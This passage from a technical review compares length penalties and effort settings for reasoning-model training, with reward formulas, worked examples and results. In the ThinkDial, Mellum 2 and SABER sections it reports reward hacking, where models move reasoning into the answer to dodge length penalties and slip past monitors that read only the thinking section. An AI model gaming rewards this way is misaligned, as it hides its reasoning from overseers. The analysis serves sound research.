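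Their cap initially cut off about 40% of rollouts, compared with 79% for Qwen3.5-4B on DeepScaleR, so it put less pressure on length. As with the first ThinkPrune model, the gains from a first round of reinforcement learning may have hidden a loss from the cap. Liu and colleagues found that a 4,096-token cap lowered the AIME accuracy of a smaller model of the same kind by 9.7 points, the largest drop on any of their tests. The recovery after raising the cap is still encouraging because it suggests that a developer can use a short cap early in training and undo much of its effect later.

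Athena-Brain-8B, a language model designed to run on robots, is another case where the tightest cap did the most harm. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens after 40 training steps. The 4,000-token cap substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token cap gave better results with only moderately longer responses. However, the reward also favoured shorter correct answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

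Yang and colleagues kept a short cap but put three mathematics problems in each prompt. The model solves them in order in one rollout of at most 8,000 tokens. The correctness reward is the share of the three problems that it answers correctly before the cap, so a rollout cut off during the third problem keeps its credit for the first two. If four unfinished rollouts have solved none, one, two and one of the problems, their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Because these rewards differ, GRPO still gets a training signal from the rollouts.

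This leaves an average of only 2,700 tokens per problem, but the models did not keep to that limit when given one problem at a time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model still wrote about 14,500 tokens per problem on AIME 2024, down from 18,100, and its score stayed at 83.3%. Its average over nine mathematics tests rose from 75.3% to 77.7%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points, or two problems, on AIME 2024 and lost the same amount on AIME 2025.

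Training also used about 80% fewer tokens per step than ordinary GRPO with a 32,000-token cap. Accuracy may have dropped so little because finished answers earned credit. Alternatively, the models may have learned to be brief only when a prompt contains three problems, in which case the prompt's form signaled how much space was available.

### Stating the budget during training

Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that an explicit signal of the budget might prevent budget internalization. If the prompt stated the cap, the model could learn to be brief only when the budget is small. Effort settings might have the same effect.

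Their own first attempt at this did not succeed. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with the true budget stated in a sentence in every prompt, a sentence the base model had largely ignored, and then tested it with and without that sentence while allowing 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokens without the sentence | Accuracy | Tokens with it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and told 4,000 | 5,600 | 52.2% | 2,500 | 38.3% |
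| Trained and told 16,000 | 10,600 | 65.0% | 9,300 | 59.4% |

The sentence now affected length, but the model told to use 4,000 tokens used far fewer and became less accurate. Removing the sentence did not restore long reasoning either. This is what one would expect from training with a single budget.

The team has not tested training with several caps, each stated in the prompt. L1-Exact was trained on many budgets, but all were below 4,000 tokens, so its results don't settle whether a model can learn to follow short budgets and keep its ability to use long ones.

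The evidence for budget internalization also comes from a narrow set of experiments. The models have at most about 5 billion active parameters, most of the tests are mathematical, and only the main AIME comparison has more than one training seed. All the reinforcement learning runs used GRPO or a close variant. The team expects other algorithms to have the same problem, since they also need a rule for scoring rollouts that reach the cap.

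## RecGPT-Mobile-V2: when a length penalty removes the reasoning

The JetBrains models still reasoned after training, though more briefly. But if a reward penalizes every token, a model can learn to stop reasoning altogether. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (RecGPT-Mobile Team, 2026) compares six rewards on the same model, one of which had this effect.

The model predicts what an online shopper will search for next, based on recent searches, clicks and purchases. For example, someone who has just bought a camera might search for a memory card. The model writes a short reasoning trace and then a single search query. The team wants the reasoning to be brief because it later trains a smaller model for phones to imitate this one.

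Several queries may suit the same shopper, so RecGPT-Mobile-V2 replaced the correctness reward with a quality score between 0 and 1. The score combines how well the query matches the shopper's actual search, how well the shopper's behaviour supports it, and how another language model, Qwen3-14B, judges it.

### A good start and a bad end

The team trained each version with GRPO for the same number of steps. Invalid outputs include empty queries and lists of several queries.

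| Reward | Quality | Invalid outputs | Responses with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 65.5% | 8.5% | 92.0% | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2% | 3.6% | 97.0% | 62 |
| Quality minus a length penalty | 64.8% | 10.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Quality gate and fixed budget | 74.0% | 3.0% | 97.4% | 42 |
| + separate budget for each input | 75.2% | 2.7% | 97.0% | 24 |
| + adjustable penalty weight | 75.7% | 2.6% | 97.6% | 20 |
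| + multiplication and rank check | 78.6% | 1.6% | 98.5% | 14 |

Rewarding quality alone improved the queries but lengthened the reasoning. With the simple length penalty in the third row, quality early in training reached 72.8%, almost matching the quality-only model, while the median reasoning length was only 6 tokens, a tenth of that model's. With further training, the share of responses containing any reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality ended slightly below the baseline.

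The early results probably looked good because the quality part of the reward was still improving the queries, while the model was losing reasoning it could mostly do without. In a separate experiment, the team gave a model ready-made reasoning and measured how much its queries overlapped with real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reasoning raised the overlap by only 0.02 when the shopper's behaviour pointed directly to the next search, but by about 0.09 when the model had to infer a need from a purchase or choose between several possible intentions.

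The model had learned to write plausible final queries with little connection to the shopper, and their good phrasing could have hidden the problem. They scored 0.81 for expression, compared with 0.76 for the quality-only model, but their score for grounding in the shopper's behaviour was half as high, at 0.39.

Before the model stopped writing any reasoning, it wrote a single reasoning token for a time. Replacing this token with a shuffled one changed quality by 0.23 points, while deleting it lowered quality by 11 points. The token therefore marked the start of the answer and did not summarize any reasoning.

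### How a short wrong answer wins

An additive penalty can cause this collapse. As an invented example, suppose the reward is the quality score minus 0.01 for each reasoning token, and the model writes two responses for the shopper who bought a camera.

| Response | Reasoning tokens | Quality | Additive reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "phone case" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | +1 | 0.30 | −1 |
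| "camera memory card" | 60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1 | 0.80 | +1 |

The short response receives 0.60 less in penalties and loses only 0.50 in quality, so the additive reward reinforces the worse query. This happens whenever a shorter answer lowers the penalties by more than it lowers the quality.

The gated reward compares lengths only among responses that reach a quality threshold, here 0.60. Only the second response qualifies, so it receives no length penalty and gets the highest reward. Exempting just the bad response from the penalty would not help, because the second response would still incur its 0.60 penalty and score lower.

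As in L1-Exact's all-correct groups, the additive penalty encourages brevity when all the responses are equally good. Once reasoning becomes rare, training can hardly bring it back. If 0.2% of responses contain reasoning, only about one in sixty groups of eight responses will include one for GRPO to reinforce.

### The repair

The team's final reward works as follows.

1. **Gate.** A response qualifies if its output is valid and its quality reaches a threshold. The training program compares lengths only if at least two responses to the same input qualify and their lengths differ.
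2. **Budget for each input.** The budget is a low percentile of the qualifying responses' lengths, within fixed limits. Inputs that need more reasoning therefore tend to get larger budgets.
3. **One-sided cost.** The cost is the number of tokens above the budget divided by the budget. Using fewer tokens than the budget earns nothing extra.
4. **Multiplication.** A qualifying response earns quality × exp(−λ × cost), subject to a minimum reward. The weight λ rises when the average cost is above a target and falls when it is below.
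5. **Rank check.** If the penalty would place a response below a clearly worse one, the program reduces the penalty. If that doesn't restore the order, it uses quality alone.

The rank check is needed because multiplication can still reverse the order of two qualifying responses. Suppose the budget is 20 tokens, and one response has a quality of 0.70 with 20 tokens while the other has a quality of 0.80 with 60. The longer response has a length penalty of 2, so with λ at 0.5 its reward is 0.80 × exp(−1) = 0.29, less than the other's 0.70. To keep the better response ahead, the program would have to reduce λ to less than 0.07.

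Most of the recovery came when the team added the gate and the fixed budget together, which raised quality from 64.8% to 74.0%. Setting a budget for each input then nearly halved the reasoning and slightly improved quality. With the complete reward, the model used 77% fewer reasoning tokens and scored 5.4 points higher than with the quality-only reward. The last step added both multiplication and the rank check, so it's unclear which of them helped.

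Surprisingly, a reward with a length penalty produced better queries than one for quality alone. Focused reasoning may help, since in the separate experiment a short summary of the evidence worked slightly better than a full five-stage analysis. But the same scorer supplied the reward and measured quality, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. The reasoning is also very short to begin with, and results at 62 tokens may not apply to mathematical traces of several thousand.

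### A penalty weight that follows the average length

*LACONIC* also adjusts the weight, λ, of its penalty for exceeding the budget. After each step, the training program updates λ:

new λ = clip(λ + η × (average tokens ÷ budget − 1), 0, Λ)

The step size η controls how fast λ changes, and Λ is the upper limit on λ. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and responses average 3,000, a step size of 0.01 raises λ by 0.005. When the average is below the budget, λ falls, and if it reaches 0, training is ordinary GRPO.

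This reward is additive and has no gate, but it has two other protections against collapse. A response gains nothing by being shorter than the budget, and the upper limit on λ stops a short wrong answer from outscoring a long correct one:

Λ = budget ÷ (rollout cap − budget)

With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a cap of 4,000, Λ is 1/3. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens exceeds the budget by 3,000, or three times the budget, so it loses at most 3 × 1/3 = 1. It can therefore tie with a short wrong answer but not score below it.

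The researchers also tested a version that rewarded responses for being under the budget. A small Qwen mathematics model's responses then shrank to fewer than 10 tokens, and its training accuracy fell from about 40% to 8%. Unlike the shopping model, it recovered and ended up about as accurate as the model trained with the normal version. This is probably because λ falls once responses are shorter than the budget, so correctness again has more weight in the reward.

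The table shows results for DeepScaleR, averaged over AIME 2024 and three other mathematics sets.

| Training | Budget | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, correctness only | – | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| LACONIC | 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| LACONIC | 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| LACONIC | 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
| LACONIC | 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
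| Fixed λ of 0.001 | 1,000 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed λ of 0.01 | 1,000 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed λ of 0.05 | 1,000 | 41.5% | 1,528 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the adjustable weight scored 5.5 points higher than a fixed weight of 0.05 at a similar length. The two smaller fixed weights left responses much longer without making them more accurate.

In these tests, the average response exceeded the budget by 23% to 64%, although the paper describes the budget as a reliable control. During training, with a cap of 4,000 tokens, the average stayed near the budget. The tests allowed 32,000 tokens and gave the hard AIME problems as much weight as the easier sets. A developer can therefore use the budget to shorten a model's responses, but not to predict their exact length on new problems.

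### A budget from the median correct response

*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets the budget for each problem to the median length of the correct responses in the current group, rather than choosing it in advance.

reward = min(1, cos(π/2 × tokens ÷ median) + 0.8) for a correct answer shorter than the median, otherwise 0

The cosine is meant to reduce the reward gradually. With the added 0.8, however, a response gets the full reward up to 87% of the median length and still gets 0.8 just below the median. At the median, the reward drops to 0.

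The four rollouts from the earlier sections include correct answers of 400, 900 and 3,000 tokens and a wrong one of 1,500. Only the 400-token answer is shorter than the median correct length of 900, so only it receives a reward. Training discourages the other two correct answers as strongly as the wrong one. If a problem is so hard that only one response is correct, that response's length is the median, so it receives no reward and the group provides no training signal.

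Despite this, the models' responses became much shorter with little loss of accuracy. The averages cover two AIME exams and tests of science, programming and instruction following.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.8% | 82.8% | 23,065 | 12,447 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 86.2% | 85.5% | 16,863 | 9,698 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 88.2% | 88.1% | 13,880 | 11,187 |

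These results depend on stopping training in time. As the model's responses get shorter, their median length falls and the budget tightens again, with no lower limit. The 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was stable until step 16 and dropped sharply after about step 20. The developer therefore has to choose when to stop training instead of choosing a budget.

Zheng and colleagues also tried adding the correctness and length rewards instead of multiplying them. Accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 82.8% for multiplication, and the reasoning did not collapse. This version kept the gate, so wrong answers still earned no length reward. The shopping model's training with a gate also did not collapse, even before the team introduced multiplication. Both results suggest that the gate matters more than how the rewards are combined.

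### Normalizing each reward separately

NVIDIA's *GDPO* normalizes the correctness and length rewards separately. In its main mathematics experiment, a response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens, so a wrong answer within the limit had the same total reward as a correct answer that exceeded it.

Separate normalization can make this worse early in training, when most responses are too long. The table shows a made-up group of responses, before GDPO does its final rescaling over the batch.

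| Response | Correctness | Length | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Long, correct | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Short, wrong | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Long, wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks the short wrong answer first because normalization gives more weight to the rarer success, and only one response met the length limit while two were correct. Later, when most responses meet the limit, correctness can be rarer and count for more.

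This may help explain the training curves for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. With both GRPO and GDPO, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered with both methods, but it recovered more with GDPO, and with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

Lowering the weight of the length reward worked poorly as a way to protect correctness. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses exceeded the limit, and only 0.25 had a clear effect. The team then gated the length reward so that wrong responses could not earn it. In the invented group, no response would earn it, because the only short one is wrong, and the two correct answers would rank first. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME 2024.

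| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, but it also led to more overlong responses. This trade-off is reasonable for a developer who wants shorter reasoning on average, though a user who needs a strict length limit might prefer the ungated version.

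### A disappointing test of per-problem budgets

Per-problem budgets worked well for the shopping model and in HMPO, but *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) found almost no benefit from them. Jayabahu and Adeleke first scored eight attempts at each of 3,000 stored problems. Under one budget for all problems, all eight attempts at a problem received the same score for about 52% of problems, which would give GRPO no learning signal on those problems. Setting each problem's budget from its own correct responses reduced that share to about 1%.

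They then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with several such budgets. Each started at the median length of the problem's correct responses and gradually moved toward the earliest point at which the model could answer correctly if forced to. The table shows results on AMC problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 6,280 | – |
| Simple length penalty | 80.3% | 5,911 | −5.9% |
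| Best per-problem budget | 83.0% | 5,996 | −4.5% |
| Per-problem budget, full training data | 79.2% | 6,264 | −0.3% |

Jayabahu and Adeleke conclude that a single reward for a trace of about 5,000 tokens can't teach a model where to stop, and can only trim the longest traces. This conclusion is too general, because HMPO shortened responses by up to 46% with a single reward per response. Even the simple penalty had little effect here, so the training may have been too weak to distinguish the methods. The result is still a useful warning that a reward can look much better on stored responses than in training.

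### Side effects of a gated penalty

A gated penalty can preserve accuracy on mathematics and still change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers looked for such changes after training Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is how many standard deviations longer a response is than the average correct response to the same problem, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.80 and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89.

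The penalty made Qwen3-4B more likely to take shortcuts. Given a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake, the original model counted the mistakes correctly 94% of the time by checking every word. The trained model was correct 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it judged whole paragraphs at once. When instructed to work step by step, it checked every word again.

In a programming task, a more heavily compressed version often left out code that it should have copied unchanged. When the researchers rearranged the code so that the omitted part needed an edit, the model included it again. The model seems to have left the code out because it only needed copying.

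On 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception, the trained models gave curt refusals more often and refusals with explanations less often. The overall refusal rate changed little.

The researchers also tested faithfulness, meaning whether a reasoning trace shows what led to the answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. As the penalty shortened the reasoning, the models openly relied on the hint in more of these traces.

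Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), mainly because they defined faithfulness differently. They searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" to check whether each trace mentioned the hint. The later researchers had a language model judge whether the trace used the hint as a reason for its answer. If a model mentions the professor's opinion but writes that it must work independently, its trace counts as faithful only under the first definition.

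The later researchers applied both definitions to Arora and Zanette's models. Counting mentions largely reproduced the original decline, while counting reliance on the hint showed an increase. The position of the hint in the prompt also made a large difference.

Reliance is the better measure for someone who reads traces to find out why a model chose its answer. Under the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for trace length, and they could not explain that part. The finding comes from one kind of test on small models. Shorter traces also don't reveal every decision. For example, when the compressed model left out code, nothing in its reasoning indicated that it would.

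## ThinkDial: three reasoning modes and reasoning that moves into the answer

The ungated length penalty in the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* made a model's reasoning disappear. Rewarding brevity can also lead a model to move its reasoning into the answer. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to offer three effort settings.

The user picks a mode through the system prompt. The High prompt gives the model unlimited time, while the Low prompt warns that every extra second is costly. None of the prompts contains a number. The modes differ in how many tokens the model should use in the thinking section, the marked part of a response that holds the reasoning trace. High mode should reason as fully as before. Medium should cut these thinking tokens by 50% and lose less than 10% in performance, and Low should cut them by 75% and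 lose less than 15%.

### Three stages of training

1. **Supervised examples.** The team took full solutions for High mode and cut their reasoning to about 50% for Medium and 25% for Low. At each cut they added a sentence such as "I need to prioritize speed, so I should stop thinking now". A model then wrote a new answer, and the team kept only correct ones. The examples averaged 9,440 tokens in High mode, 5,125 in Medium and 1,303 in Low. The Low average is under a quarter of the High one partly because the team added 800 easy GSM8K problems with no reasoning at all.
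2. **Warm-up.** The model had 95 steps of reinforcement learning in High mode, without a length term, to bring it to its best accuracy.
3. **Length rewards.** Another 40 steps used a different length reward for each mode.

In the JetBrains experiments, fine-tuning on artificially cut solutions damaged long reasoning more than any of the reinforcement learning runs did. ThinkDial uses the same kind of example, but only with the Medium and Low prompts, and its High mode kept its full accuracy. This supports the JetBrains team's suggestion that an explicit signal could protect long reasoning. But the protection has limits, because when the ThinkDial team doubled the number of mode examples from 6,000 to 12,000, reasoning became shorter in every mode and accuracy fell.

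### The length reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + α × length part + leak part

For a correct answer, the length part is:

0.5 − (tokens used − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

"Shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. The length part runs from 0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. For wrong answers, positive values are replaced with 0, so a wrong answer can't earn anything for being short. The weight α is 0 in High mode, 0.5 in Medium and 1 in Low. The leak part, explained below, is the same for all responses whose answers contain no reasoning.

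The table gives the advantages for the four rollouts from the earlier sections, assuming that none of their answers contains reasoning.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | correct | +0.58 | +0.94 | +1.11 |
| B | 900 | correct | +0.58 | +0.74 | +0.79 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | +0.58 | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| D | 1,500 | wrong | −1.73 | −1.60 | −1.36 |

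The reward only favours responses that are shorter than others in the same group, and it contains no 50% or 75% target. When all the answers in a group are correct, dividing by the standard deviation cancels α, as it did in L1-Exact, so Medium and Low get identical advantages. On easy problems, the difference between these two modes therefore has to come from the supervised examples.

### Results by mode

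He, Yuan and colleagues plot accuracy and thinking tokens for each mode but give numbers only for a combined score. For High, the score is the percentage of accuracy kept from the original model, which had ordinary reasoning training and no modes. For Medium and Low, it is the average of that percentage and the percentage of tokens saved. Medium would score about 70 and Low about 80 if they just met their targets.

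| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 108.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.1 | 70.2 | 107.6 |
| GSM8K | 99.3 | 98.7 | 100.8 |

Low mode's AIME scores don't support the paper's claim that the modes reach their targets. Its score of 63.4 on AIME 2024 means that the percentage of tokens saved and the percentage of accuracy kept add up to 126.8. If Low mode saved 75% of the tokens, it kept only about 52% of the accuracy, and if it kept 85% of the accuracy, it saved only about 42% of the tokens. Medium mode comes close to its targets on both exams.

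Medium and Low modes both scored 99 on GSM8K, so they must have saved almost all the tokens. That is hardly possible unless the score counts only thinking tokens, because even a brief answer uses some. Medium mode was supposed to halve the reasoning, but here it was nearly as short as Low, which is what we would expect if α makes no difference on easy problems.

Leaving out the supervised mode examples reduced High mode's accuracy on AIME to about 85% of the original. High mode never had a length penalty, but the penalties on the other two modes affected it too. A model trained on the supervised examples without reinforcement learning scored slightly better than ThinkDial in Low mode on both AIME exams. The reinforcement learning mainly helped the two longer modes.

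### Reasoning length hacking

During training, the model was writing less in the thinking section and continuing its reasoning in the answer. ThinkDial calls this "Reasoning Length Hacking".

The incentive is easiest to see in a reward that counts only thinking tokens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, minus 0.0001 for each thinking token. The numbers below are invented.

| Response | Thinking tokens | Answer tokens | Total | Reward, thinking counted | Reward, total counted |
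|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,000 | 400 | 4,400 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning moved | 2,000 | 2,300 | 4,300 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Reasoning shortened | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Moving the reasoning halves the counted length and reduces the total by 2%. A reward that counts only thinking tokens gives the second and third responses the same score, so the model may learn whichever is easier. Moving the reasoning is usually easier, since the model doesn't have to find a shorter solution.

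But ThinkDial's length part counts the whole response, so this can't fully explain why reasoning moved into the answer there. The team attributes the shift to the supervised examples. Cutting a trace to a quarter of its length often left the problem unsolved, so the newly written answer had to finish the reasoning. Reinforcement learning then made this more common because reasoning in the answer helped the model stay correct. The reward formula allows this because, without the leak part, even the longest correct response in Low mode earns 0.5, while a wrong one earns at most 0.

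In one of the paper's examples, the model has to count the triples of whole numbers that satisfy two equations. In its thinking section, it only restates the problem and defines two sums. It then works through the algebra in the answer, where it writes "But wait" and corrects a mistake before reaching 601.

### The leak penalty

The leak part of the reward is −0.5 if the answer section contains any of a list of words and phrases that suggest continued reasoning, such as "Wait", "Actually", "Alternatively" and "However". Otherwise, it is +0.5.

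The team compared models trained with and without this penalty by counting thinking tokens and total tokens in each mode on both AIME exams, GSM8K and GPQA. Without the penalty, thinking tokens fell, but answers grew so much that total tokens rose. With it, thinking sections became shorter and answers stayed brief. Token counts are good evidence because a model can't lower them just by avoiding the listed words. The comparison covers only length, so it doesn't show whether the penalty lowered accuracy.

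The penalty is crude because "However" can belong in a finished explanation, and a model can keep calculating without using any word on the list. The penalty can also make a wrong response score higher than a correct one. In Low mode, the longest correct response with one "However" in its answer scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while the shortest wrong response with a clean answer scores 0.5.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the answer's length instead. The model chooses whether to use a thinking section, and a correct answer earns a reward of 2 without the section and 1 with it. To stop the model from reasoning in the answer, the method sets a separate limit for each problem, at twice the average length of the answers that follow a thinking section. If those answers average 400 tokens, a response without a thinking section may use 800. A longer one earns −2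 even if it is correct.

An earlier method, AutoThink, had no such limit. When Gan and colleagues tested the model from its first training stage on AIME 2024, responses classed as "non-thinking" averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in responses with a thinking section. The model with the new limit averaged 995 tokens in its non-thinking responses. But it skipped the thinking section in only 1.7% of its AIME 2024 responses, compared with 22.8% for AutoThink, so this average comes from very few responses.

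### Who is affected

Users pay for reasoning wherever the model writes it. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the markers around a thinking section only show software where the trace begins and ends, and that the price of a response depends on how many tokens the model generates. At $10 per million tokens, the original response in the invented example costs 4.4 cents and the one with moved reasoning costs 4.3 cents, even though it has half as many thinking tokens.

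Moving reasoning into the answer also matters to anyone who reads the thinking section to check how a model reached its conclusion. In the example, the thinking section makes up 91% of the original response but 47% of the response with moved reasoning. The moved reasoning is still visible in the answer, but a monitoring program that reads only the thinking section would miss it.

Reasoning can also move into the answer for reasons other than length rewards. Models that Wu and colleagues interrupted partway through their reasoning continued it in the answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched off, and another language model judged that 92% to 100% of their responses still contained reasoning. That figure overstates the problem, because the sample prompt in the paper asks the model to reason step by step. A comparison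 with an ordinary model is better evidence. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 4,062 tokens and solved 24.0% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 1,729 and solved 6.7%. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the same pattern and calls the switched-off mode "a softened form of thinking".

### Mellum 2: reasoning without a thinking section

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a 12-billion-parameter programming model from JetBrains. The Thinking version writes a reasoning trace before it answers, while the Instruct version is meant to answer directly. In an early reinforcement learning run, the Instruct version began to reason in its answers. One mathematics response included the line "Wait, let me check online or think again."

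The correctness reward probably encouraged this, since reasoning helps on hard problems and the answer was the only place for it. The team responded with a concision penalty. It counts words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", and multiplies the reward for a correct response by a factor that falls in three steps as the count rises. They didn't apply it to tasks where such words belong in the output. Unlike ThinkDial's subtraction, this multiplier can't push the reward for a correct response below that of a wrong answer that earns nothing.

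The team counted these words in mathematics responses from near the end of training.

| Training | Words per response | Words per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.3 | 0.75 |
| With the penalty | 0.6 | 0.21 |

The reward penalizes the same words that the team counted, so we would expect the count to drop even if the model had only learned to avoid them. But the responses also seem to have become much shorter. Dividing one column by the other gives roughly 9,700 characters without the penalty and 2,900 with it, so the model seems to have dropped much of the reasoning itself. Kojic and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of the two runs. The finished Instruct model solved 41.7% of AIME problems, up from 29.9% before reinforcement learning, so it still improved with the penalty in place.

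### SABER and AdaCtrl

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, offer four modes, which the user chooses through the system prompt: NoThink, FastThink, CoreThink and DeepThink. FastThink and CoreThink state a token limit for the thinking section, and DeepThink has none. During training, the limit depends on how long the original model reasoned about the problem. If it used up to 4,096 tokens, the usual limit is 128. If it used between 4,096 and 16,384, the limit is 4,096. The reward gives 1 for a correct answer and makes these deductions:

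- 1 for a wrong format
- 0.4 for exceeding the limit
- 0.4 for using less than 20% or more than 120% of the original model's thinking tokens

The last rule should keep the model from skipping reasoning, but it conflicts with the 128-token limit. If the original model used 3,000 thinking tokens, a response has to use at least 600 to avoid one deduction and at most 128 to avoid the other. A 100-token trace and a 2,000-token trace each lose 0.4, so the model gains nothing by keeping to the limit. This conflict occurs whenever the original length is between 640 and 4,096 tokens. It may explain why FastThink still averaged 1,563 thinking tokens on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 2,899 with a smaller one.

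In *AdaCtrl*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), the model chooses the mode itself by starting its response with an "[Easy]" or "[Hard]" tag. The user can override that choice by supplying the tag.

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise −1) + 0.5 × tag part + 0.5 × length part

The tag part is 1 if the tag fits the problem, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if it is missing. A problem counts as easy if more than 62.5% of the rollouts in its group are correct. The length part applies only to responses tagged "[Easy]" and falls from nearly 1 for very short responses to 0 for the longest in the group. On a hard problem, a false "[Easy]" tag lowers the reward by 0.5 and a short response can add back slightly less than 0.5, so the correct tag always gives a slightly higher reward.

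The table gives results on MATH-500 for 7-billion-parameter versions of both systems. They started from different models, so their accuracy is not comparable.

| System | Mode | Accuracy | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | DeepThink | 91.9% | 6,265 |
| SABER | CoreThink | 90.1% | 2,820 |
| SABER | FastThink | 86.5% | 1,563 |
| SABER | NoThink | 85.1% | 0 |
| AdaCtrl | Hard | 71.2% | 5,960 |
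| AdaCtrl | Chosen by the model | 74.0% | 3,196 |
| AdaCtrl | Easy | 70.8% | 653 |

SABER's NoThink mode shows zero tokens because Zhao and colleagues count only the thinking section, both in the reward and in the results. NoThink scored just 1.4 points below FastThink, and 6 points above the original model with its thinking switched off. The model may have learned to solve problems more directly or to reason in the answer. Telling these apart would require the answer lengths, which Zhao and colleagues don't report.

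AdaCtrl counts tokens in the whole response, so its figures would include any reasoning moved into the answer. Its tags had a large effect on length. On AIME 2024, the model solved 14.6% of problems with 1,652 tokens in Easy mode and 21.7% with 17,563 in Hard mode. When it chose the mode itself, it labelled nearly all AIME problems hard and scored 21.3%. On GSM8K, it labelled more than 99% of problems easy and scored 91.0% with 349 tokens. Forcing Hard mode there raised the score to 92.6% but made responses nearly six times as long.

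## DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: an effort setting trained into a deployed model

*e1*, published by Kleinman and colleagues at Amazon in October 2025, replaced the token ceiling with a percentage of effort, measured against the model's usual length on each problem. Users therefore didn't have to guess how hard a problem was. DeepSeek later trained a similar setting into a commercial model, using a different reward. Both settings are continuous, unlike ThinkDial's three named modes.

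### Effort relative to the model's usual length

Each of Kleinman and colleagues' training prompts ends with a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort." The percentage ranges from 20% to 100%. For each prompt, the training program samples 16 rollouts and averages the lengths of the correct ones.

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and tokens used < effort × 2.5 × average correct length, otherwise 0

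The limit equals the average at 40% effort and is two and a half times the average at 100%, where it affects only unusually long responses. The table gives GRPO advantages for the four rollouts from earlier sections, whose correct answers average 1,433 tokens.

| Rollout | Tokens | Answer | 100% effort (limit 3,583) | 50% (limit 1,792) | 20% (limit 717) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | correct | +0.58 | +1 | +1.73 |
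| B | 900 | correct | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 |
| C | 3,000 | correct | +0.58 | −1 | −0.58 |
| D | 1,500 | wrong | −1.73 | −1 | −0.58 |

A hard problem gets a higher limit because its correct solutions are longer. Like the median in HMPO, the limit also falls as the model's responses get shorter. Response lengths kept falling through training, while accuracy rose at effort levels of 70% and above.

At equal accuracy, the trained models used 2.0 to 3.4 times fewer tokens on average than the models they started from, and the smallest model saved the most. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, did not regain its original accuracy on MATH-500 even at full effort, where it was 3 points lower. In a comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, *e1* reports better results than L1-Exact and slightly better results than L1-Max at effort levels above 60%, but claims no advantage at lower levels.

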